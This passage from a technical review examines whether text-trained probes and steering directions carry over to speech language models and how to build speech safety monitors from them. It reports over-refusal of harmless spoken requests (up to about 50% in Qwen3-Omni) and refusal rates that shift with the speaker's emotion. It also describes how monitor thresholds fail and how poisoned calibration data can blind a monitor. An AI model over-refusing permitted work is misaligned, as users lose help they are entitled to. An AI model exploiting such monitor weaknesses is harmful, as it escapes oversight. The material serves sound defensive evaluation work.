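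Billa also added babble from several voices to the recordings. With the babble as loud as the speaker, a pipeline of Whisper and a text model lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points on tasks that depend only on the words. The speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 90.4% to 80.2% on sentiment, while the pipeline lost 2.6 points. Billa attributes the pipeline's smaller losses to Whisper's varied training data, but this can't be the whole explanation because Qwen2-Audio's encoder also started from Whisper.

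These results cover the model's answers, not text-fitted tools. A researcher could test whether noise also disrupts a tool by scoring the tool only on noisy requests that the model can still repeat correctly.

### Would a text-derived direction find emotion?

The logit lens is also a text-derived tool, because it uses the backbone's output directions for words. *AudioLens* applied it to prompts ending in phrases such as "The speaker's emotion is" and calculated the average layer at which the right word stood out from the other options. In Qwen2-Audio, this was about layer 24 for gender and layer 30 for emotion, close to the top of the network. Gender also came first and emotion last in the other two models, Qwen-Audio and DeSTA2.

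A text-derived direction can detect emotion, at least when the prompt asks about it, which an ordinary request doesn't. *AudioLens* also found that when the models named an attribute, they drew mainly on the audio positions instead of gathering the information earlier at text positions. A text-derived emotion probe at the readout position could therefore detect nothing in a normal conversation, even if the emotion is readable at the audio positions.

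Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, trained emotion probes in Qwen2.5-Omni on text, audio or images and tested each on the other two formats. All six combinations beat the 20% accuracy expected from guessing among five emotions. A probe trained on audio was right 56% of the time on text, but transfer from text to audio was weaker.

The formats seem to share mainly information about how pleasant an emotion is and how aroused the person is. When Wang and colleagues removed those two dimensions, transfer fell to 18%. A text-derived direction might therefore separate joy from sadness in a voice but confuse anger with fear, which are both unpleasant and highly aroused. Recordings used to test this need neutral words, because otherwise the probe may succeed by detecting emotion in the words rather than in the voice.

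The probe detected emotion most accurately at the last layer, but adding a joy direction there had no more effect on the model's answers than adding a random one. Adding it at four layers between 10 and 22 made the answers much more joyful, including answers to recordings. The researchers built this direction from text, audio and images, so the result doesn't show that a direction built from text alone would have worked.

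Work on images suggests that a text-derived direction can still be useful when it has low similarity to the direction derived from another modality. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, derived emotion vectors from written stories and from pictures. The story and picture vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, but steering with the story vectors changed how the models interpreted faces about as well as steering with the picture vectors did. This doesn't prove that the models normally detect an angry face along the story direction, because steering can push a model towards the word "angry" whatever is in the picture.

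For speech, several studies have looked for individual neurons. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, found neurons in three models whose removal mainly impaired recognition of one emotion. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the researchers chose the 0.5% of neurons most specific to each emotion, once from recordings and once from photographs of faces. Switching off the matching neurons lowered accuracy on emotional speech:

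| Model | Accuracy before | Neurons found from speech | Neurons found from faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.9% | −14.9 points | −8.5 points |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 27.5% | −5.3 points | −4.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.9% | −11.7 points | −7.3 points |

Switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by less than half a point, so the models must share some of the neurons they use to recognise emotion in voices and faces. If the shared neurons represent the concept of sadness, it might be possible to find them using text as well, as Lin and colleagues' concept-neuron results suggest. But many of the neurons are in late layers, where they may partly represent the choice of an answer. Text-derived neurons could then match the answer without detecting anything in the voice. The models were also only moderately better than guessing among five emotions.

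Emotion in a model's own speech also seems to depend on the language-model backbone. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) found that the most effective neurons for controlling emotion were in the backbone's middle and late layers. Changing neurons in the later components that produce the sound had almost no effect. A text-derived tool applied to the backbone therefore at least targets the right part of the model, but the researchers identified the neurons using successful spoken outputs and didn't test text.

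The emotion directions in Moshi also came from recordings. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, a probe could tell five emotions apart at every layer, with 60% accuracy at layer 8. But the directions for anger, happiness and surprise were hard to distinguish, while sadness was clearly separate. An anger direction built from half the speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with one built from the other half, and 0.60 with the surprise direction. A text-derived direction might capture what anger, happiness and surprise share, but it would be less likely to reproduce how they differ in sound.

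About a third of the apparent similarity between Moshi's emotion directions came from using the same speakers for each emotion. A direction derived from written stories wouldn't have that problem, because text contains no recorded voices. It may therefore represent the general concept of an emotion more cleanly but miss how a particular speaker expresses it.

### How delivery changes safety behaviour

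How a request is spoken can change whether a model refuses it. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 520 harmful requests synthesised in six emotions, with the same words and speaker. In MiniCPM-o 2.6, the share of requests without a refusal ranged from under 5% to almost 24%, depending on the emotion. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it stayed below 1%. This measure checked only for standard refusal phrases. When a language model judged the content of MiniCPM-o 2.6's answers, it found between 3% and 8% unsafe, so the effect on actual harm was smaller.

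Whether models refuse harmless requests also depends on how the requests are spoken. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests requests that only sound harmful, reports that Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of them in a male voice and 41.8% in a female voice. Faster speech led to more wrong refusals in one model and fewer in another. In *RoleBreak* (2026), a test of spoken role-play, changing only the user's emotion moved a model's safety score by up to 4.5 points. A text-fitted refusal probe that gives the same score to every version of a request would miss these changes.

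In other cases, the model ignores a cue that should change its answer. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined harmless words with a voice or background that makes the usual answer inappropriate, such as a child asking how to use a power drill. They counted how often the model mentioned the cue and either added a warning or declined. For comparison, they gave three text models a written description of the same cue and used the safest result.

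| Cue | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini-3-Pro | Text model with written cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 0.0% | 39.5% | 92.5% |
| Angry voice | 0.0% | 16.3% | 88.8% |
| Slurred speech | 2.7% | 76.1% | 100.0% |
| Child in the background | 0.0% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Unsafe background sound | 2.8% | 50.9% | 100.0% |

The leading models could usually identify the cue when asked directly, so they often had the information but didn't use it. The comparison is imperfect because only one of the three text models, Gemini-3-Pro, was also among the speech models tested, and a cautious answer that didn't mention the cue earned no credit. Still, a harm probe fitted on text would probably rate the child's question as harmless, and the model would answer it, so the probe would predict the model's behaviour correctly but miss the danger.

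Training can change whether a model responds to how something is said. In an example from *ParaBridge* (2026), a baseline without such training gave fearful and excited speakers essentially the same answer, while a version trained to act on delivery reassured the fearful speaker. A text-trained tool that was safe to use on the baseline might miss something important in the trained model, so it needs testing again after such training.

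*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's own delivery also matters. The study ran 38 scripted conversations with OpenAI's gpt-realtime, keeping the user's voice the same and changing only whether the model replied in speech or text. In the last turn, the user asked the model to provide ongoing company or act as a therapist. The model agreed in 58% of conversations when it replied in speech and 63% when it replied in text, a difference well within chance.

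The spoken replies to that last request were shorter, faster, lower-pitched and quieter than those at the start of the conversation. A transcript would not capture these vocal changes, and a tool that reads only the backbone's text might miss them too. The study doesn't show that the user's delivery changed the model's behaviour, and some of the vocal change may be due to different words.

### Testing with the same words and different delivery

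A test for these blind spots keeps the words fixed, varies the delivery and compares the tool's score with what the model does. For request $x_i$ in delivery $d$, let $s$ be the probability of refusal that the tool predicts, and let $b$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The average changes from a neutral reading are

$$\Delta s_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[s(x_i,d)-s(x_i,\text{neutral})\big], \qquad \Delta b_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[b(x_i,d)-b(x_i,\text{neutral})\big]$$

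If $\Delta b_d$ is large and $\Delta s_d$ is close to zero, the tool misses something that affects the model. Two more probes help explain why. One is a refusal probe fitted on speech with varied delivery. The other is trained to distinguish each delivery from the neutral reading, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

In this example, one actor reads 100 borderline requests in five ways. All the numbers are invented.

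| Delivery | Refusals predicted by text-fitted probe | Refusals predicted by speech-fitted probe | Actual refusals | Delivery probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 41% | 42% | – |
| Angry | 41% | 24% | 22% | 92% |
| Slow | 40% | 41% | 42% | 90% |
| Slightly breathy | 40% | 41% | 42% | 51% |
| Whispered | 55% | 42% | 41% | 95% |

Anger lowers refusals by 20 points, but the text-fitted probe barely changes. The speech-fitted probe follows the drop, so the activations contain the relevant information along directions that the text-fitted probe doesn't use. Whispering, by contrast, strongly changes the text-fitted probe's output but makes no difference to the model. Slow speech can be read from the activations but has no effect on refusals. The backbone probably doesn't represent the breathy voice, although a more flexible probe might still find it.

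Averages can hide changes that cancel out, so it helps to compare the neutral and angry readings of each request. Suppose the model refuses 23 requests only in the neutral reading and three only in the angry one. If anger made no difference, a split at least this uneven among 26 changed answers would happen less than once in 10,000 tests. A second neutral recording of every request shows how much the score and the answers vary without any intended change in delivery.

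The recordings also need checking, since a model may mishear angry or whispered words. In VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic clips with a word error rate above 5% and had people check a sample to see whether the intended cue was audible. If the text-fitted probe responds to one of the benchmark's written cues, such as "The speaker sounds angry", and not to an angry voice, the model can represent the idea but doesn't detect it in sound.

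A final intervention can test whether the model uses the direction. In the example, the researcher would remove the average difference between angry and neutral readings from the activations at the audio positions. If refusals then rise from 22% towards 42%, and removing a random component of the same size doesn't have this effect, the model's refusals depend on something the text-fitted probe doesn't detect.

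## Using a text-trained probe as a safety monitor for speech

A safety monitor must decide during a conversation whether to raise an alarm. The simplest monitor that uses activations scores each request with a harmfulness probe and flags any request whose score reaches a threshold. A probe trained on text can fail on speech even when a request is harmful only because of its words, and the most common measure of probe quality may not reveal the failure.

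### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Suppose that on written prompts, harmful requests score +2 on average and benign ones score −2. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The rows below show what happens if speech changes the scores in different ways. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Harmful mean | Benign mean | Threshold | AUROC | Harmful requests detected | Benign requests flagged |
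|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Speech, all scores 1.5 lower | +0.5 | −3.5 | 0 | 0.998 | 69.1% | 0.02% |
| Speech, all scores 1.5 higher | +3.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.998 | 99.98% | 30.9% |
| Speech, all scores 1.5 lower | +0.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Speech, groups half as far apart | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.921 | 84.1% | 15.9% |

Lowering every score by 1.5 doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same, but the monitor now misses almost a third of harmful requests. Lowering the threshold by 1.5 fixes this completely.

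Speech can easily cause such a shift. A linear probe's score is $w^{\mathsf{T}}x+b$, so if speech moves the average activation by $\delta$, every score changes by $w^{\mathsf{T}}\delta$, regardless of what the speaker is asking for.

If speech brings the probe's scores for harmful and benign requests closer together, changing the threshold cannot restore the lost separation. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign requests, the probe would detect 95.3% of harmful requests on text but only 37.2% if the two groups' scores were half as far apart. The AUROC in the second case would still be 0.921, which looks respectable despite the low detection rate.

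No one seems to have published measurements of this shift for a harmfulness probe on speech. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured it for text models when the model changes and the prompts stay the same. They fitted probes on one version of a model, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the same probes and thresholds to the next version. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, occurred between the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, although AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Between one Mistral chat version and the next, detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

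These failures occurred even though the activations were very similar. CKA between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B was above 0.99 at every layer, but the false-alarm rate roughly tripled. Ultravox changed its backbone similarly between versions 0.2 and 0.6, so a threshold set for the older version might be wrong for the newer one even on written prompts.

In most cases, Shire and Kim could explain the change in false alarms from just the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. This gives a quick way to check a text probe on speech before anyone has collected harmful recordings. If benign recordings have a mean score of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected false-alarm rate at threshold $T$ is about

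$$\hat{F} = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.33 flags 1% of benign text. If benign speech had a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the same threshold would flag about 6.4%. In the study's tests on model updates, a check of this kind caught 92% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and raised an alarm in about 10% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught 2%.

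Similar shifts occur when the language of the prompt changes. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three text models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training data and 43.9% in languages with little. A harmfulness direction fitted on the first group of languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the second, but harmful prompts scored lower than in the first. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold.

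Images produce a shift in the other direction. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found that safe and unsafe images both scored high along a refusal direction fitted on text. They corrected this by subtracting the average activation for plain images in random colours. A speech version could use silence or neutral sounds. But subtracting a fixed average only changes the bias of a linear probe, as it does for an SAE's encoder. This is equivalent to moving the threshold, so it can't improve the probe's AUROC. D'Incà and colleagues did see better separation, but they measured it with cosine similarity, which can rank inputs differently after an average is subtracted. Setting the probe's threshold on ordinary benign speech is simpler, and such speech is closer than silence to what the monitor will process.

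### One decision per request or one per position

A monitor can score a request once or at every position. Scoring every position lets it react before the speaker has finished, but gives it many more chances to be wrong. If the probability of a false alarm is $p$ at each of $n$ positions and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, this gives about 4% for a written prompt of 40 tokens, 22% for a ten-second recording with 250 audio positions, and 78% for a one-minute recording. A false-alarm rate that was acceptable for text could make the monitor useless for speech, even if the probe works equally well at each position.

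Real errors aren't independent. Neighbouring audio positions often belong to the same word, and attention carries earlier words forward, so a harmless phrase such as "kill the process" could raise the score at dozens of positions in a row. The same number of errors would then affect fewer recordings. If the 250 positions behaved like 25 independent groups of ten, only 2.5% of benign recordings would trigger an alarm. But a speaker's voice or a constant hum might raise every score in a call, so the same callers would keep triggering false alarms.

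The false-alarm rate for whole recordings can't be calculated from the rate per position. A better method is to take the highest score in each benign recording and set the threshold from those values. The recordings need to be about as long as real requests, because a longer recording has more chances to produce a high score.

Smoothing also reduces isolated false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that score every token as a model writes. With smoothing, the probes treat content as harmful only if the scores stay high over consecutive tokens. A smoothing window chosen for text would be too short for audio, because 16 text tokens correspond to four or five seconds of speech, while 16 audio positions cover only 0.64 seconds. Matching the text window would take 100 to 130 audio positions, but a window that long could average away a brief response to a single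 dangerous word.

A probe can also monitor the model's answer instead of the user's request. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the backbone writes its answer as text, so a text-trained output probe would run on ordinary text tokens, and the number of positions wouldn't increase. The activations at these tokens still depend on the recording through attention, so the probe's threshold needs testing on spoken conversations too. Monitoring the answer detects a problem only after the model has started to respond.

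Applying the probe once per request, at the readout position, avoids repeated chances for error. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) provides some evidence for this choice. It trained probes to warn that a recording doesn't contain enough evidence to answer a question. At the last prompt position, they scored 0.73 to 0.77 from layer 16 upwards. Probes that used the average over audio positions did no better than chance, perhaps because the model has to combine the question with the recording before it can tell whether the evidence is sufficient. Harmful wording is present in the recording itself, so averages over positions may work better for a harmfulness probe.

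Full-duplex models such as Moshi have no readout position, so a monitor must score them continuously. At 12.5 steps a second, an hour-long call has 45,000 steps. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would produce an average of 45 false alarms an hour, whether or not the errors are independent.

### Has a text-trained probe worked on speech?

The most direct test is in *Local or Escalate?* (2026), which used a probe to predict when a speech model would answer a question wrongly, so that the system could pass the question to a stronger model. It trained the probes only on activations from 600 written questions, then tested them on the same questions in a synthetic voice. Probes at layers from just over halfway up the network onward scored 0.81 to 0.87 on speech, and the probe at the layer chosen for deployment scored 0.855. On 200 human recordings of new questions, the probe at that layer scored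 0.760 in MiniCPM-o 4.5, while one at a slightly later layer scored 0.800.

This is good evidence that a text-trained probe can extract useful information from speech. The drop on human recordings could be due to the voices, the new questions or both. The probe predicts when the model will answer incorrectly, which may be harder to recognise in advance than a harmful request. If 0.80 is an AUROC and the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would catch only about 13% of the failures. That may be enough to route some questions to a better model, but far too low for a safety alarm.

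Poor scaling can also hide useful information. Wang and colleagues studied emotion across text, audio and images, and assigned each activation to the emotion with the nearest average. Accuracy was only 24% to 40% because one or two directions dominated all the averages. It rose above 90% after whitening, which rescales the activations so that no direction dominates.

No published study appears to have trained a harmfulness probe only on text and reported its detection and false-alarm rates on speech. OMNIGUARD, by Verma and colleagues, comes closest, but its audio classifier was trained on speech. They used the U-Score to choose layer 21 of LLaMA-Omni, averaged that layer's activations over each prompt, and trained a small network with two hidden layers on the averages. They made the training audio by converting the English prompts they had used for text with the Kokoro speech synthesiser.

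The classifier averaged 93.1% accuracy on nine audio test sets, ranging from 82.0% on a set of toxic and harmless online comments to 98.9% on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. The average probably overstates its usefulness as a monitor, because at least five of the nine sets appear to consist almost entirely of harmful requests, and a classifier that flagged everything would score almost perfectly on those. The evidence for this makeup is that a guard model that hardly ever flagged anything scored close to 0% on the text versions of those five sets, but about 50% on the comments. The 82.0% on comments is therefore the most informative figure. A text version of OMNIGUARD scored higher, at 93.2%, but it used a different and much larger model, so the switch to speech may not be the only reason for the difference.

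Most of the test recordings also came from Kokoro, so the results don't show how well the classifier would work on human voices. OMNIGUARD supports detecting harmful speech at layers where speech and text are similar, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained on text alone would work there.

Research on text shows why the choice of benign test prompts matters. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) applied probes trained on English to nine other languages. When the benign prompts were ordinary instructions, a probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.977 in Amharic and 0.991 in Swahili. With benign prompts that resembled harmful ones, the figures fell to 0.561 and 0.786, while French stayed at 0.993. Balani and Panda argue that the threshold correction of Aziz and colleagues may hide a weaker representation of harm. Probe results on clear English speech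 might be closer to those for French than to those for Amharic, but a test that used only ordinary instructions as benign prompts couldn't establish this.

A probe's AUROC can also stay nearly the same when the direction it is meant to detect rotates considerably. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) applied probes from four base models to models trained further from each one. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the XSTest prompts changed by at most 0.027. But at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful in another test set. On that test set, a simple classifier that used only the characters in the prompt came within 0.03 of one probe's AUROC. A speech probe should therefore have to beat a similar classifier on the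 transcript, since otherwise it may be detecting little more than keywords.

Developers already use activation probes in deployed systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes for cyber misuse worked well alongside separate classifiers, but that both had difficulty with inputs unlike their training data. According to Shire and Kim, Google used findings from its probe research when it deployed misuse probes in Gemini. No developer seems to have published detection and false-alarm rates for an activation probe on spoken requests, so it is unknown whether the probes now in use work as well on speech as on text.

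### Choosing a monitor

There are four ways to build a monitor from existing text tools. A fifth option is to use a guard model that accepts audio directly. A guard model is a separate model trained to judge whether a request or answer is harmful.

| Monitor | Extra cost | What it can cover | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text probe, unchanged | Almost none | Harmful wording | The threshold is wrong for speech |
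| Text probe, recalibrated | About 1,000 benign recordings | Harmful wording | Few false alarms but poor detection |
| Probe retrained on synthetic speech | Synthesising a few thousand prompts and collecting activations | Harmful wording | Human voices, accents and noise |
| Text classifier on a transcript | A transcriber and a classifier for every request | Harmful wording, even if the speech model is closed | Misheard words, and danger in tone or background sound |
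| Audio guard model | A second speech model for every request | Wording, and possibly tone and sounds | Delay, and poor results on natural speech |

*Reusing the probe unchanged* adds little computation because the speech model has already computed the activations. In OMNIGUARD's speed test on written AdvBench prompts, its classifier took 0.04 seconds, while separate guard models took 4.85 to 410 seconds. But evidence from model updates and other languages suggests that a threshold could easily be wrong on speech if it hasn't been tested there.

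Recalibrating the probe fixes the false-alarm rate without any harmful recordings. When Shire and Kim reset their thresholds on 1,000 benign prompts, the average false-alarm rates returned to within about 4% of the 1% target. With 1,000 recordings, only about ten determine a 1% threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 100 recordings, the threshold would depend on just one.

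The recordings also need to come from a trusted source, which makes unchecked live calls risky. In the study's attack tests, placing ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000 supposedly benign ones raised the threshold so far that the monitor detected less than 2% of harmful prompts. Even clean benign recordings can't be used to measure how many harmful requests the monitor misses. In the invented example with the two groups closer together, recalibration would reach exactly 1% false alarms while missing 63% of harmful requests.

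*Retraining on synthetic speech* can correct a change of direction, which recalibration can't. OMNIGUARD's text training set had only 2,800 English examples, so retraining need not take much data. Adding some human recordings and using several synthesisers would probably make the probe more reliable, as long as the harmful and benign prompts use the same voices.

*Running a text classifier on a transcript* avoids the question of whether a probe transfers from text activations to speech activations. It is also the only one of the four options based on text tools that works with a closed model. People can read the transcript to find out why the monitor made a mistake. In Billa's tests with background voices, a transcribe-then-answer pipeline lost less accuracy than the speech models. But a transcript contains neither the speaker's voice nor the background sounds, so the monitor can't detect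 that the person asking how to use a power drill is a child.

*Audio guard models* are newer. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe one in *OMNIGUARD: Unified Omni-Modal Guardrails with Deliberate Reasoning*. It shares its name with the probe-based system, but it writes a judgement and an explanation. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Omni to do this on more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful items detected. The larger version had an F1 of 87.8% on synthetic readings of written safety prompts, but only 43.7% on MuTox, a collection of speech labelled for toxicity.

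They also trained a version without audio examples, which provides some evidence on transfer. Its average F1 on audio was 65.1%, compared with 64.6% for versions trained with audio but without another format. Audio examples therefore seem to have added little to what the model learned from other formats. The comparison is not entirely fair, because one of the versions trained with audio was trained without text, which lowered its score on the synthetic readings. The training also changed the model itself, so the result doesn't show that a fixed text probe would transfer.

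Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, found the same contrast between test sets. Their 7-billion-parameter guard model had an F1 of 100% on AdvBench with audio but 45.4% on MuTox, even though its training data included MuTox examples. Qwen3-Omni scored 99.8% on AdvBench without special training as a guard. AdvBench is too easy to distinguish between these models, and if it contains only harmful requests, it cannot measure false alarms. GuardReasoner-Omni writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which adds delay in a live conversation. The guard model of Zhu, Wen and colleagues gives its verdict before explaining it, but they report that writing the explanation also slows the system.

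Published evidence supports using a transcript classifier by default to detect harmful wording, and an audio guard model where tone or background sounds matter. A recalibrated probe is more useful as a low-compute first stage that flags requests for a slower monitor to check. If harmful and benign scores stay as far apart as they were originally, a threshold that flags 5% of benign requests would catch 99.1% of harmful ones. If the gap halves, the probe would catch only 64% at the same 5% rate, and the slower monitor would never check the rest. The probe therefore needs to pass its own test before it is used this way.

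Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Curse* that closer alignment between speech and text can also carry weaknesses in a model's text safety into speech.

### An acceptance test

A deployment test should use the same model version, layer, positions and audio processing as the final system. The limits below are examples. An operator should choose limits that suit the harm at stake and write them down before running the test.

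1. **Set the limits.** For example, the monitor may flag at most 1% of ordinary benign recordings and 5% of benign recordings that sound harmful, and must detect at least 90% of harmful ones.
2. **Collect the recordings.** Use 1,000 benign recordings to set the threshold and at least 1,000 others to test it. Add at least 300 harmful requests and 300 benign ones with similar wording. Include human voices, and match the lengths, accents, languages and noise expected in use.
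3. **Test the written versions.** Run the same requests as text through the speech model before testing any recordings.
4. **Test the recordings with the text threshold.** Count false alarms per recording, not per position, and report detection and AUROC as well.
5. **Reset the threshold if necessary.** Use only the recordings set aside for this purpose, then repeat the test on the others.
6. **Compare it with alternatives.** Run a text classifier on the transcripts, and fit a second probe on speech at the same layer and positions.
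7. **Check the groups separately.** Report the results for each language, accent, noise level and recording length, and test the same words in different deliveries.
8. **Repeat the test after updates.** A new backbone, audio encoder, projector or prompt template can all change the scores.

The number of recordings limits how certain the results can be. If the monitor detects 90% of 300 harmful requests, the true detection rate is probably between about 86% and 93%. If it raises no alarms on 300 benign recordings, its false-alarm rate could still be 1%. Results for small groups of recordings are less certain, so especially important groups need more recordings.

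Passing this test shows that the monitor detects harmful requests, but the model may still comply with them. The operator therefore also needs to test the model's answers. Foo and Lee likewise warn against relying on probes alone.

| Result | Likely reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All limits met with the text threshold | The probe and its threshold both transfer | Reuse the probe and keep checking its false-alarm rate |
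| AUROC similar to text, but too many false alarms or missed requests | Speech shifts or rescales the scores | Reset the threshold and test again |
| Text probe poor, speech-fitted probe good | Harmfulness lies along a different direction in speech | Retrain on speech |
| Both probes poor, transcript classifier good | The chosen layer or position lacks the information | Try another layer or position, and use the transcript classifier meanwhile |
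| Good on synthetic voices, poor on human ones | The test or training speech was too uniform | Add human recordings before deployment |
| Good on ordinary benign requests, poor on those that sound harmful | The probe relies on alarming words | Retrain with similar benign requests, or use the probe only as a first stage |
| Wording detected, but danger in tone or background missed | The probe doesn't respond to these sounds | Add an audio guard model and test it on the same recordings |
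| No monitor meets the limits | None of the available tools is reliable enough | Restrict the voice service or have people review risky requests |
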